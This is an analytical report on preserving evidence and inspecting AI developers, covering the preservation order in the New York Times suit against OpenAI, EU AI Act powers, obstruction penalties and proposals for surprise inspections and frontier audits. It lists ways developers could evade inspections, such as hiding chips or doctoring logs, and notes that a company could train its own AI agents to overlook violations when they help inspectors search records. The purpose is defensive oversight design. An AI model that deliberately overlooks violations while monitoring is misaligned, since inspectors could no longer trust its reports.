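*The Times* sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, and wrote to it a month later about its duty to preserve ChatGPT's output. OpenAI continued to permanently remove conversations within 30 days after users deleted them, as it normally did. In January 2025 the news organizations asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set the deleted conversations apart or anonymize them, and what law prevented it from doing so.

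By May, OpenAI had still not told Judge Wang whether it would take such steps without an order. On May 13, 2025, 503 days after the lawsuit began, she directed it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Under a 30-day deletion policy, most conversations that users had deleted before mid-April could no longer be saved.

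In a letter dated the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would make it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people, as well as to businesses and governments. It also argued that the deleted conversations would add nothing to the tens of billions it had kept.

The second argument works only if the deleted conversations resemble the rest. When Judge Wang refused to reconsider, she returned to a hypothetical she had raised in January, that a user who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. Suppose that 1 percent of conversations reproduce news articles, and that users delete half of those but only a tenth of all others. Articles would then appear in about 0.56 percent of the surviving conversations, so even a random sample of them would understate copying by almost half.

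The judges had no measurements of this effect when they ruled. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). That inference seems a reasonable basis for keeping the conversations until somebody could check, though it doesn't show how many such users there were.

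The order had several exceptions. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the business and university versions of ChatGPT as unaffected. The order also didn't affect programmers who send requests directly to OpenAI's models under a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores those exchanges and the order didn't require it to start.

Judge Wang also told OpenAI that the order would not last forever and that nobody would make users' data public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). On October 9 she approved an agreement between the parties that ended the ongoing duty as of September 26, 2025. According to Duane Morris's summary, OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and continue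 preserving data from selected accounts. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open the stored data.

The parties still dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the order. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the news organizations suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that it took no steps to comply. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations chosen for a sample, about 5 percent, because it had deleted them before it handed over the sample in December 2025. They also say that since the lawsuit began, OpenAI has deleted billions of conversations and compressed tens of billions more into a form that nobody can search.

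These are an opponent's claims, and for the part of the period before December that fell after September 26, OpenAI no longer had to keep every conversation. Even then, the ordinary duty to preserve evidence would probably have covered conversations that the parties had already picked out for the case. In February 2026, Judge Wang said compliance was an "ongoing issue." In March she postponed a decision on sanctions but ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In August OpenAI denied violating the order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). There seems to be no public ruling on the sanctions motion as of early December.

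### Grok and the AI Office's new power

A regulator can order a company to keep records without going to court or accusing it of anything. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered Elon Musk's platform X to keep all internal documents and data about the chatbot Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*. Earlier that week, the Commission had condemned Grok's images of unclothed women and children as illegal. The order expanded a 2025 order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. It did not open a new formal investigation.

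On January 26, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, 18 days after it confirmed its order for X to keep records. Without the order, X could have lost some short-lived records while the Commission was deciding whether to investigate. The order also covers records that X creates later in 2026, such as messages about how to fix Grok.

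Since August 2026 the AI Office has had a very similar power. Article 75a(6)(b) of the European Union's AI Act lets the Office require a company to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. The provision doesn't require the Office to suspect a breach first, and it sets no maximum period. An official worried about a company's logs could therefore use this power before deciding whether an inspection is worthwhile.

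The power applies to the same AI systems as the AI Office's power to inspect, so it probably would not cover the undeclared training run in the opening example. The three articles that the Commission uses to supervise models contain no matching power. A request for documents under Article 91 might partly serve the same purpose, because the Commission can fine a developer that supplies an incomplete answer. But a request that names particular documents doesn't clearly stop the developer from deleting others.

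Article 75a(6)(b) applies to "operators", which include companies that develop, use, import or distribute an AI system. A cloud company that only rents out chips doesn't seem to be an operator, so the AI Office may be unable to order the most useful outside party to keep its records. The developer might also claim a right to comment before the order is issued, as it might before an inspection, but the exception for urgent cases should normally apply, because the order is meant to prevent the loss of evidence.

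### What deletion costs the company

The European Commission has fined companies for interfering with antitrust inspections even when it lost no evidence. An IFF employee deleted messages exchanged with a competitor during the 2023 inspection, but the inspectors recovered them on the spot. Macfarlanes' *Gone but not forgotten* explains that the Commission first set the fine at €31.8 million, or 0.3 percent of the company's turnover, citing the employee's seniority and intent. It then halved the fine to €15.9 million because IFF admitted the deletion at once and helped restore the messages.

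The EU's courts upheld a €38 million fine against E.ON over a damaged seal on its door, even though E.ON suggested that vibrations or a cleaning product might have caused the damage. This strictness helps inspectors, who often can't say what was in a missing file.

Fines for obstruction are small next to the fines for the conduct that companies may be hiding. EU law caps the fine for obstructing an antitrust inspection at 1 percent of turnover and the fine for the antitrust breach at 10 percent. In the earlier example, the chance of proof was 80 percent with the evidence and 20 percent without it. At those odds, a company facing the maximum antitrust fine would save an average of 6 percent of its turnover by destroying the evidence, and would lose at most 1 percent for obstruction even if the Commission always noticed. The Commission can narrow the difference by increasing the antitrust fine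 when a company has obstructed an inspection, but only if it can still prove the antitrust breach.

Lawyers quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Fine a warning on 'dawn raid' data deletions* (2024) say it is undecided whether the Commission could punish a company whose messages were deleted automatically under a routine policy before inspectors arrived. They expect that the Commission could penalise a company that didn't switch off automatic deletion when officials asked it to. An early retention order would therefore save the records and also remove the excuse that the deletion was routine.

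American federal courts are more lenient when records are lost by accident. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only if a company failed to take reasonable steps to keep an electronic record it had a duty to keep, and the record can't be restored or replaced from other sources. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as barring the company from relying on an incomplete set of records. The judge must still find intent before allowing an adverse inference or ending the case, as would be true in the xAI dispute. The rule probably wouldn't have covered IFF's messages, because inspectors recovered them.

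The plaintiffs suing OpenAI have asked for both kinds of remedy. They want the judge to stop OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations in its defense, and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles. That finding would spare them from proving something that the deletion may have made impossible to prove. If ChatGPT rarely reproduced their articles, the finding could also give them a better result than the real logs would have.

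Delaware's court found recklessness in the wrestling case and took a middle course. It presumed certain facts in the plaintiffs' favor, including that the controlling shareholder had chosen the buyer before the company began reviewing its options. The defendants can rebut those facts only with clear and convincing evidence. A similar rule might suit missing compute logs. A regulator could presume that an unexplained month of computing was used for training unless the developer proves otherwise with bills, customer records or another system's logs.

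The threat of prison can deter employees who don't mind their employer being fined. Destroying records to obstruct a US federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. In January 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission rewrote their standard preservation letters to cover disappearing messages, as Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) recounts. The Justice Department warned that failing to produce such messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges.

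### What it costs to keep everything

Keeping compute logs is cheap. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips records 50 measurements per chip every 15 seconds. A 30-day run would produce about 86 billion readings. Prometheus stores each reading in one to two bytes, so the whole run fits in at most about 170 gigabytes. At a typical cloud price of $23 per terabyte per month, storing it costs about $4 a month, or less than $250 for the full five years in which the Commission can impose a fine.

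Checkpoints cost more to store. A checkpoint from which a developer could resume training takes up roughly 14 bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. Saving one every hour for 30 days would fill about 1,000 terabytes and cost about $23,000 a month to store. Keeping one a week would cost about $130 a month and still let inspectors see how the model developed.

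Having lawyers review records usually costs more than storing them. OpenAI estimated that the ChatExplorer logs would fit in a spreadsheet of less than two gigabytes. Judge Wang calculated that if the newspaper's lawyers spent one minute checking each of the 80,000 entries for confidential material, the review would take 1,333 hours and cost about $1 million. This expense arises when someone demands the records, so it is more a reason to limit what companies hand over than to let them delete records.

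The strongest objection to long retention concerns privacy, and it applies mainly to conversation logs. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, and many of them rely on being able to delete those conversations. When a court orders a company to keep deleted conversations, people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit lose privacy. The stored conversations also become a target for hackers and dishonest employees, and other litigants or the police may ask for them later. Storing them separately and restricting access, as OpenAI says it does, reduces these risks, but deleting them would be safer.

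Removing personal details can damage the evidence. Before handing over the 20 million conversations, OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI had to produce a version with fewer redactions.

Measurements of chip speed and power use would reveal an undeclared training run, and they contain almost no personal information, so the privacy objection barely applies to them. A law could require developers to keep these measurements for five years while leaving ordinary conversations on a 30-day deletion schedule. Officials could then order a developer to keep particular conversations when they had a reason, much as the October 2025 agreement replaced a blanket duty with a list of accounts. Targeted orders would still miss some evidence, because investigators may not know which conversations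 matter until an AI system has caused harm.

### The order is also a warning

A preservation order has to reach whoever controls the records, so that person learns what investigators want. An employee with something to hide may delete records before the technical staff have switched off automatic deletion. The order does make deletion riskier, because nobody can call it housekeeping afterwards, and this will restrain a company that fears the penalty. It does much less to restrain a company that would be ruined if its original violation came to light. In the Grok case the warning probably did little harm, since X already knew from the public scandal that regulators were interested.

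Inspectors can avoid most of the problem by delivering the order as they arrive. Courts can make a company hand over records sooner, which shortens the time it has to destroy them. Once the other side has a copy, the company can no longer destroy the evidence by deleting its own. In October 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents sooner in a trade-secret lawsuit brought by Apple, calling Apple's worries about preservation "well-taken" (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*).

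A third party that already holds the records can preserve them without the developer knowing. Under the US Stored Communications Act, a government agency can require a cloud provider to preserve its records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal demand. The agency doesn't need a judge's approval for the preservation request, and the law doesn't require the provider to tell its customer. The request covers only records that exist when it arrives, so investigators still have to send it before the provider's logs expire.

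A cloud provider's copy of a developer's files may be of limited use. If the developer encrypted the files and holds the only key, the provider can preserve them, but only the developer can read them. Billing records and logs of chip use would remain readable because the provider creates those itself. If the developer owns its data center, there may be no outside provider to ask. A usable copy will then exist elsewhere only if the developer was required to deposit one before anyone suspected it of wrongdoing.

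## Should a regulator stop the harm first or secure the evidence first?

A preservation order protects records but leaves a harmful AI system running. An order to stop the system ends the harm, but the developer may change or delete whatever caused it. How much evidence is lost depends on how the developer stops the harm. Suspending a chatbot cuts off users' access but leaves the model on disk. Patching the chatbot replaces part of it, such as the filter that blocks forbidden requests, and investigators may be unable to reproduce the harmful behavior unless someone kept the old version. Deleting the model destroys the most evidence and is irreversible.

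Waiting to build a case also has drawbacks. People continue to suffer the harm, short-lived logs expire, and the developer has more time to hear about the investigation and destroy records.

A public first move warns every other company with the same problem. Some will fix it, but others may delete the test results showing that they knew about it. Antitrust inspectors reduce this risk by searching several suspected companies on the same morning.

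### Repairs after a serious incident

The EU AI Act deals with this conflict most directly in its rules on serious incidents, such as a death or major damage to property. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report such an incident, investigate it without delay and take corrective action. Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes.

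The provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, so a company that emailed them at 9:00 and replaced its filter at 9:05 would seem to have complied. The restriction also mentions only investigations, so a provider could argue that an urgent repair is instead corrective action, which the same paragraph requires.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is broader and covers any change that could hinder the authorities' assessment, including software updates, new settings, overwritten training data and edited log files. This reading protects evidence better, but even final guidance doesn't bind a court.

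The reporting deadlines leave another gap. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report after learning of an incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or harms people across several countries. The authority then has seven days to act. In an ordinary case the total can reach 22 days, so measurements that last 15 days could expire a week before the authority has to act. The Act already accepts an incomplete first report, so lawmakers could reasonably require a one-line notice within a day. California's law on frontier AI cuts its 15-day deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

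The developer may also hear about an incident before the regulator does. Under the draft guidance, companies that use a high-risk system should inform its provider within 24 hours, and then the authorities. This helps stop the harm, since usually only the provider can fix the system, but it also gives the provider a head start on investigators.

These rules, like the others for high-risk systems, will have no practical effect until December 2027. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models already have to document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the Act doesn't require them to inform anyone before they alter the model.

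### Confessions and leaks

As act legal notes, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason to stay silent, but a developer that has broken the rules may also want a smaller fine in return for reporting. Authorities that set fines over AI systems must consider whether the company reported its own breach, but the Act's article on fines for model developers doesn't mention self-reporting.

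The earlier example of a developer deciding whether to destroy a log shows how large a discount might have to be. The fine for the violation and the penalty for destroying evidence are each 100, and destruction costs the developer 10. If the chance of an unannounced inspection is 28 percent, a developer that stays silent keeps its log and expects to pay 22.4 (0.28 × 0.8 × 100). Confessing would save it money only if doing so cut the fine by more than about 78 percent.

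Suppose that employees become more willing to report violations, which raises the chance of an inspection to 60 percent. Staying silent then costs the developer 48 on average if it keeps the log and 40 if it destroys the log in advance, so it destroys the log. A discount of more than 60 percent would make confessing cheaper than either option. Encouraging whistleblowers without offering leniency can therefore lead developers to destroy more evidence. The effect would be weaker if employees also reported the deletion.

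In EU antitrust law, the first member of a cartel to come forward can escape its fine entirely. To qualify, it must keep its application secret and must not have destroyed evidence while considering whether to confess. It must also leave the cartel at once, unless the Commission wants it to stay so that the other members don't suspect an inspection. The Commission then knowingly lets the harm continue in order to secure evidence, which is easier to defend when the harm is inflated prices than when an AI system is injuring people.

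Leniency works against cartels partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that breaks a rule alone has no partner who could confess, but it may fear that its own employees will report it.

Whether an employee's report puts evidence at risk depends on who receives it. If she tells a regulator privately, inspectors can arrive unannounced. If she tells a journalist, the developer learns of the accusation when the journalist asks for comment, and can start destroying evidence. An internal report also warns the company. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, the company then has about three months to respond, long enough for logs kept for 90 days to be deleted.

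The directive lets employees report directly to the authorities without reporting internally first. It also protects some who go public because they fear that someone would otherwise hide or destroy the evidence, although the publicity may itself prompt someone to do so.

### Acting before a case opens

The European Union's Article 75a(2) lets the AI Office use its powers before it opens an investigation and has to notify the company, even after a complaint. The Office can therefore inspect first, then open the investigation, and restrict the system last.

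Restricting the system first would spread news of the case to more authorities. The AI Office has to inform one national authority before an inspection. Before it withdraws a system, it has to notify the authority for each market affected, which could mean all 27 member states. If a national authority is the first to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

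The European Commission is better equipped to stop harm from general-purpose models than to secure evidence. Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation on these models lets it order temporary restrictions, called interim measures, before it opens proceedings. It can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the rules, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The equivalent antitrust rule also requires the damage to be irreparable.

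Interim measures can still be slow. In 2019 the Commission took almost four months after opening its case against the chipmaker Broadcom to impose them, the first time in 18 years that it had used this antitrust power. It may use them more often. Crofts (2026) reported in *Interim curbs on corporate conduct are 'increasingly important,' EU's Ribera says* that the EU's antitrust commissioner considers them vital in fast-moving technology markets.

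The Commission has no express power to make a model developer keep its logs, but it could try to order this through an interim measure, since the regulation doesn't limit what these measures may contain. A developer could object that the power is for preventing damage to the public, not protecting evidence. It could also dispute that the Commission has this power over model developers at all, because the AI Act's own articles on them don't mention interim measures.

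If the Commission stops the harm first, it still has plenty of time to fine the developer, but the logs will expire long before that time runs out. The five-year limit on fines starts again each time the Commission requests documents, asks for access to a model or invites the developer to a structured dialogue, normally up to a total of ten years.

A quick settlement can also end the search for evidence too early. If a company under investigation promises to fix its system, the AI Office can make the promise binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information, and the European Commission can do the same in cases about models. But officials would probably need the company's records to prove this, so a settlement should require the company to keep them.

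### One chatbot, two orders of action

Suppose a developer updates its chatbot on March 1 and weakens the filter on its image generator. The chatbot begins producing 1,000 nude images a day of real people who never consented. The AI Office finds out on March 11 and needs four days to prepare an inspection.

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. To prove a breach, the AI Office has to show what the developer did about complaints and how the filter worked at the time, before any repair replaced it.

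| | Suspend on March 11, inspect on March 15 | Inspect on March 15, then suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Further images | None | About 4,000 |
| Warning to the developer | Four days | None, unless somebody leaks the plan |
| Proof of how the filter worked | The developer's copy, if it kept one and left it unchanged | A copy that inspectors make while the filter is in use |
| Proof of how staff handled complaints | Whatever the developer has not deleted by March 15 | Whatever exists when inspectors arrive |
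| Server logs with a 15-day lifetime | Complete, if the developer left them alone | Complete |

If the developer is honest and saves the old filter, suspending first prevents 4,000 images and loses almost no evidence. If the developer is dishonest, the AI Office could still use victims' copies of the images to prove that the chatbot made them, but it might be unable to prove that the safeguards were unreasonable, because the developer could have swapped in a better filter and claimed it had been there all along.

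The better order therefore depends on how likely the developer is to destroy evidence and on how much good a proven case would do. Let g be the chance that a warned developer destroys the evidence. Let V be the future harm that proof would prevent, for instance by deterring other companies, measured in days of the present harm. As before, losing the evidence cuts the chance of proof from 80 to 20 percent. Waiting d days to inspect first is then worthwhile if

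0.6 × g × V > d.

When a developer is certain to destroy the evidence, a four-day wait is worthwhile if proof would prevent more than about seven days of similar harm. If the chance of destruction is one in four, proof would have to prevent more than about 27 days. If the AI Office could prepare in one day, those thresholds would fall to about two and seven days. A standing inspection team might therefore do more to ease the conflict than any rule about which step comes first.

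The AI Office could also combine the two steps. On March 11 it could order the developer to suspend the chatbot, change nothing else, and give an outsider a copy of the filter and logs within hours. A dishonest developer could still delete some records, but it would have only hours to do so instead of four days.

### When the harm is severe

The formula doesn't automatically favor acting first when the harm is severe, because proof would then prevent severe harm later too. But V is a guess about how companies will react to a fine, and an official would have trouble using it to justify several nearly certain deaths while the regulator gathers evidence.

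Severe harm may also grow while officials wait. If it doubled every day, four days of waiting would allow 15 times the first day's harm, compared with four times if it stayed constant. Even if the developer were certain to destroy the evidence, proof would then have to prevent 25 times the first day's harm to justify the wait.

Severe harm also tends to leave evidence that the developer can't delete, such as hospital records and victims' own copies of their chats. Losing the developer's records then weakens the case less.

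These reasons seem strong enough to justify suspending a system immediately when lives are at risk, but they don't justify letting the developer repair or delete it before anyone has made a copy. If nobody can work out what went wrong, the developer may fix the wrong thing and the harm may return, perhaps in another product built on the same model.

American air accident rules make a similar compromise. An airline may move wreckage to rescue people or protect the public, but should first photograph and sketch it if possible. Records can still expire after the danger has been stopped. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The pilots landed safely, but nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only the last two hours of sound and recorded over the accident.

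### Deleting models and data as a remedy

Some remedies require a company to destroy evidence. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had gathered through a Facebook app, along with any algorithms derived from that data, as Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* recounts. A later order required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete any model it had built even partly from its users' biometric data, according to Skadden (2021). The FTC reasoned that a company shouldn't keep the benefits of data it had no right to use.

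The FTC may now be less willing to impose strict orders on AI companies. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* describes the FTC's decision to cancel an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. That case concerned how customers might misuse the tool, so it is weak evidence of what the FTC would do about improperly collected data.

An agency has usually finished its own investigation and no longer needs the model by the time it orders deletion. Users with their own lawsuits, or regulators in other countries, may still need it. Deletion also makes the order harder to enforce, because an investigator checking whether the company is still using the model under another name would want to compare the suspected copy with the original.

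A company's written assurance is a poor substitute for that comparison. In 2015 Facebook told Cambridge Analytica to delete Facebook users' data, and it later accepted Cambridge Analytica's written assurance that it had done so. In March 2018 journalists reported that copies survived.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it downloaded from pirate libraries handles evidence more carefully. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. Anthropic must certify the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers, and may keep the books it scanned. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved the settlement on July 20,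 2026, which puts the deadline around August 19.

Under the agreement's exception for evidence, Anthropic doesn't have to do anything that conflicts with a court order or its "existing legal preservation obligation". This matters because 350 valid opt-out requests removed 1,802 books from the settlement, and some of their authors have sued separately. One of them, Daniel Benjamin Gilbert, sued in May 2026 for damages and the destruction of the pirated material, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. If Anthropic destroyed its copy of his book before the case ended, he could lose evidence he needs to win.

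The exception relies on Anthropic to judge correctly which files it must keep, and the word "existing" may exclude future lawsuits. Authors who accepted the settlement can still sue over what Anthropic's models write and over anything the company has done since August 25, 2025.

Anthropic states that it did not train any of its commercially released language models on any part of the two pirated collections. Later plaintiffs may find this claim harder to check without the pirated files, because a book's text in the training data could also have come from a scan. A court could reduce this problem by making Anthropic deposit a list of the pirated files and their digital fingerprints before deleting the files.

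The court rejected one author's request that Anthropic delete its models because the request went beyond the settlement. Investigators can't study what a model can do from a fingerprint alone, so a court that does order deletion could have an outsider keep one encrypted copy of the model. Someone might steal that copy, and people whose photos or writing were wrongly used to train the model might reasonably object to anyone keeping it.

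## What short-notice inspections of AI developers have been proposed?

EU officials can now make unannounced visits to inspect a chatbot, but not to look for an undeclared training run. Researchers, campaign groups and members of Congress have proposed ways to close gaps like this one. Some proposals would send inspectors by surprise, while others would station them inside the company, send them after an incident or send them on a fixed schedule. Nobody seems to have tried the most demanding proposals at a leading AI developer, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

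Several of the designs come from research on treaties between states. They assume that a developer's own government might help it cheat, which is a harder problem than a regulator usually faces with a domestic company.

### Counting chips by surprise

In an appendix to his study of nuclear verification, Baker sketched how inspectors could check compliance with a treaty that required states to register every advanced AI chip and its location. Inspectors would arrive at a data center at a random time with short notice. They would pick serial numbers from the register at random, ask to see those chips and check that nobody had tampered with them. They would also search for chips missing from the register. Baker chose short notice, random timing and sampling because they save effort and prevent cover-ups.

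Inspectors can keep visits manageable by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a data center declares 10,000 chips but has secretly sent 500 of them elsewhere. Each chip that inspectors pick has a 95 percent chance of being there, so the chance that all n chips they pick are there is about 0.95ⁿ. If they check 45 chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is just over 90 percent. If only 100 chips were missing, they would have to check about 230 to have the same chance.

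Baker doesn't say how many hours "short notice" means, and the time between naming the chips and seeing them could matter more. On average, only two or three of the 45 named chips would be among the missing 500. An operator with a day to produce them could bring those few back, and the inspection would find nothing wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to go to the racks as soon as they had named the chips. An operator could also move chips out of a room that inspectors haven't reached yet during the visit. Baker proposes posting inspectors at the exits to check whatever leaves, and installing cameras.

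He also estimated the worldwide workload, using deliberately cautious assumptions. If there were 2.5 billion AI chips and a violation needed 10,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year, or roughly one in 4,300, for a 90 percent chance of catching it. He estimated that the disruption to data centers would cost about three times as much as nuclear inspections, as a share of the world economy, but warned that these figures are very rough.

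A chip count can reveal that someone has moved hardware out of reach, but it can't show what the chips were used for last month. Baker relies on monitoring features built into the chips for that. Sampling also works better for chips than for messages, because a large violation involves thousands of chips, while perhaps only one email in a million shows who approved it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that governments could start physical inspections immediately if states granted access. International inspectors would count the chips in each data center and install security cameras, mainly to make sure the chips stay there.

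Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting to find out what the chips did. The data center keeps a register of its jobs, and inspectors verify a selection by rerunning parts of them on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The 30-day run in the opening example used 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours. A data center that couldn't explain 500,000 chip-hours in a month could have hidden only about 7 percent of such a run. But ten such data centers could together complete a run in about six weeks, so inspectors would have to add up unexplained chip-hours across sites and months.

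Another of their ideas depends much less on logs. Inspectors could limit the connections running in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions in text, which requires sending little data, but it couldn't efficiently share a training run with other groups. An inspector can examine a cable long after a log would have expired, but cameras and seals would have to rule out the cable having been swapped in the meantime.

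### Visiting the developer's offices

Wasil and colleagues would send an international team to the developer as well as inspectors to data centers, because inspectors who see only the data center may never learn what the developer's staff knew. The team would review code, check that the developer had carried out its safety tests and put its safeguards in place, and interview key staff about their concerns. Other inspectors would visit data centers and chip factories. These visits could be periodic or continuous, or take place at short notice if another country suspected a violation.

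Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade each kind of inspection:

- A data center could hide unauthorized hardware or doctor its logs.
- A developer could conceal code, or finish a project inside an organization that hasn't registered as an AI developer.
- A chip factory could conceal some of its production capacity.

Surprise inspections would help against some of these tricks more than others. Hiding racks of hardware takes time, so inspectors who arrived without warning might catch the operator halfway through. Surprise would do little against an operator that falsified its logs continuously, because the false logs would be ready whenever inspectors arrived. It would also do nothing about an unregistered organization that inspectors had never heard of. To find one, Wasil and colleagues suggest looking at outside signs such as electricity use, customs records, large payments and tips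 from insiders. They argue that several imperfect methods can make up for one another's weaknesses, but they leave it to future work to test this by having one team try to cheat while another tries to catch it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give visits to suspected sites a smaller part. They describe six main layers of verification, each meant to be able to detect violations without the others:

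- security features inside the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

Some proposals include inspections for undeclared computing clusters only as a supplement to other measures, because inspectors must first find out where the clusters are. A developer could hide a cluster underwater or spread its training over many small sites.

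The interviews are the part of this scheme most like an inspection of a developer, and they need no new technology. They work because a large project is hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's Gemini paper. If inspectors met staff regularly and in person, an employer would find it harder to stop a whistleblower from reaching them. A violator could confine the secret to a few trusted people, and Baker and colleagues expect this to get easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

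### Audits that assume deception

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for unannounced visits to AI companies. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length of audit | Can it detect a hidden training run? | Rough cost | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
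| AAL-1 | A few weeks | No | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | No | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years, continuously | Yes, if large and if compute accounting works | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Yes, even against active deception, within the limits of the technology | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

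At AAL-4 the auditor assumes that the company may be lying, whereas at AAL-1 the auditor takes most of what it says at face value. Several independently selected audit teams would work without relying on one another. They would inspect buildings and interview staff at short notice, and make regular unannounced visits. They could inspect training data, model weights and records of important decisions, and would destructively test some hardware for tampering. Insiders could earn bounties for reporting computing power that the company had not declared. Logs designed to reveal any edit would run throughout.

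This design addresses more kinds of evidence loss than most. The logs would expose alteration, the surprise visits would make staging harder, and a second team could catch what the first had missed or ignored. It would still fail against unforeseen evasion methods or chips compromised in the factory.

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-4 "appears infeasible" today. The late-2027 date depends on large investments starting soon, and they stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. The $5 million estimate for AAL-4 looks low. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, it would pay for ten people, which isn't many for several independent teams with continuous duties. But even $50 million would be a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on training.

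AAL-4 is difficult mostly because of the technology it requires, such as hardware that can prove what it has been running. Surprise visits don't require this technology, so a regulator could add them to an AAL-2 audit now, though it would learn less from them while the company could still edit its logs unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, so under their plan most audits would not include surprise visits for some time.

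### Inspectors who stay

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers on August 5, 2026, proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection" to enforce a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Each country would station inspectors permanently inside the other's leading AI companies, which would make surprise visits unnecessary. The inspectors would work alongside the staff, question them and examine the hardware. They could also read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of computing use.

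Most of this needs no new technology, because the companies already log their experiments and computing jobs. According to AI Frontiers, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. The inspectors could follow jobs as they ran, starting with those that used the most computing power. In the opening example, the inspectors could have seen the run in January, while every measurement of it still existed.

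No human team could read everything. If 5,000 employees each sent 50 messages a day, and an inspector took five seconds to read each one, a single day's messages would occupy 43 inspectors for eight hours. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors direct AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, to search the material for possible violations. Outside agents seem much safer, because a company could train its own agents to overlook violations.

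Inspectors with permission to read records would also need the right to copy important ones to a system the company doesn't control. They would still miss anything staff discussed on private phones, such as the conversations xAI's executives allegedly had on Signal.

AI Frontiers compares the inspectors it proposes to those at banks and nuclear power plants. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes a closer precedent for rival states, in which 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and for 13 years watched every truck that left. Those inspectors were looking for missile-sized objects, whereas a developer can send a model out over a network cable.

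In the nuclear industry, inspectors can be based on site and still surprise staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. Its rules forbid plant staff from telling others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. A similar rule at an AI company could stop an engineer from warning colleagues that an inspector was on the way to their floor.

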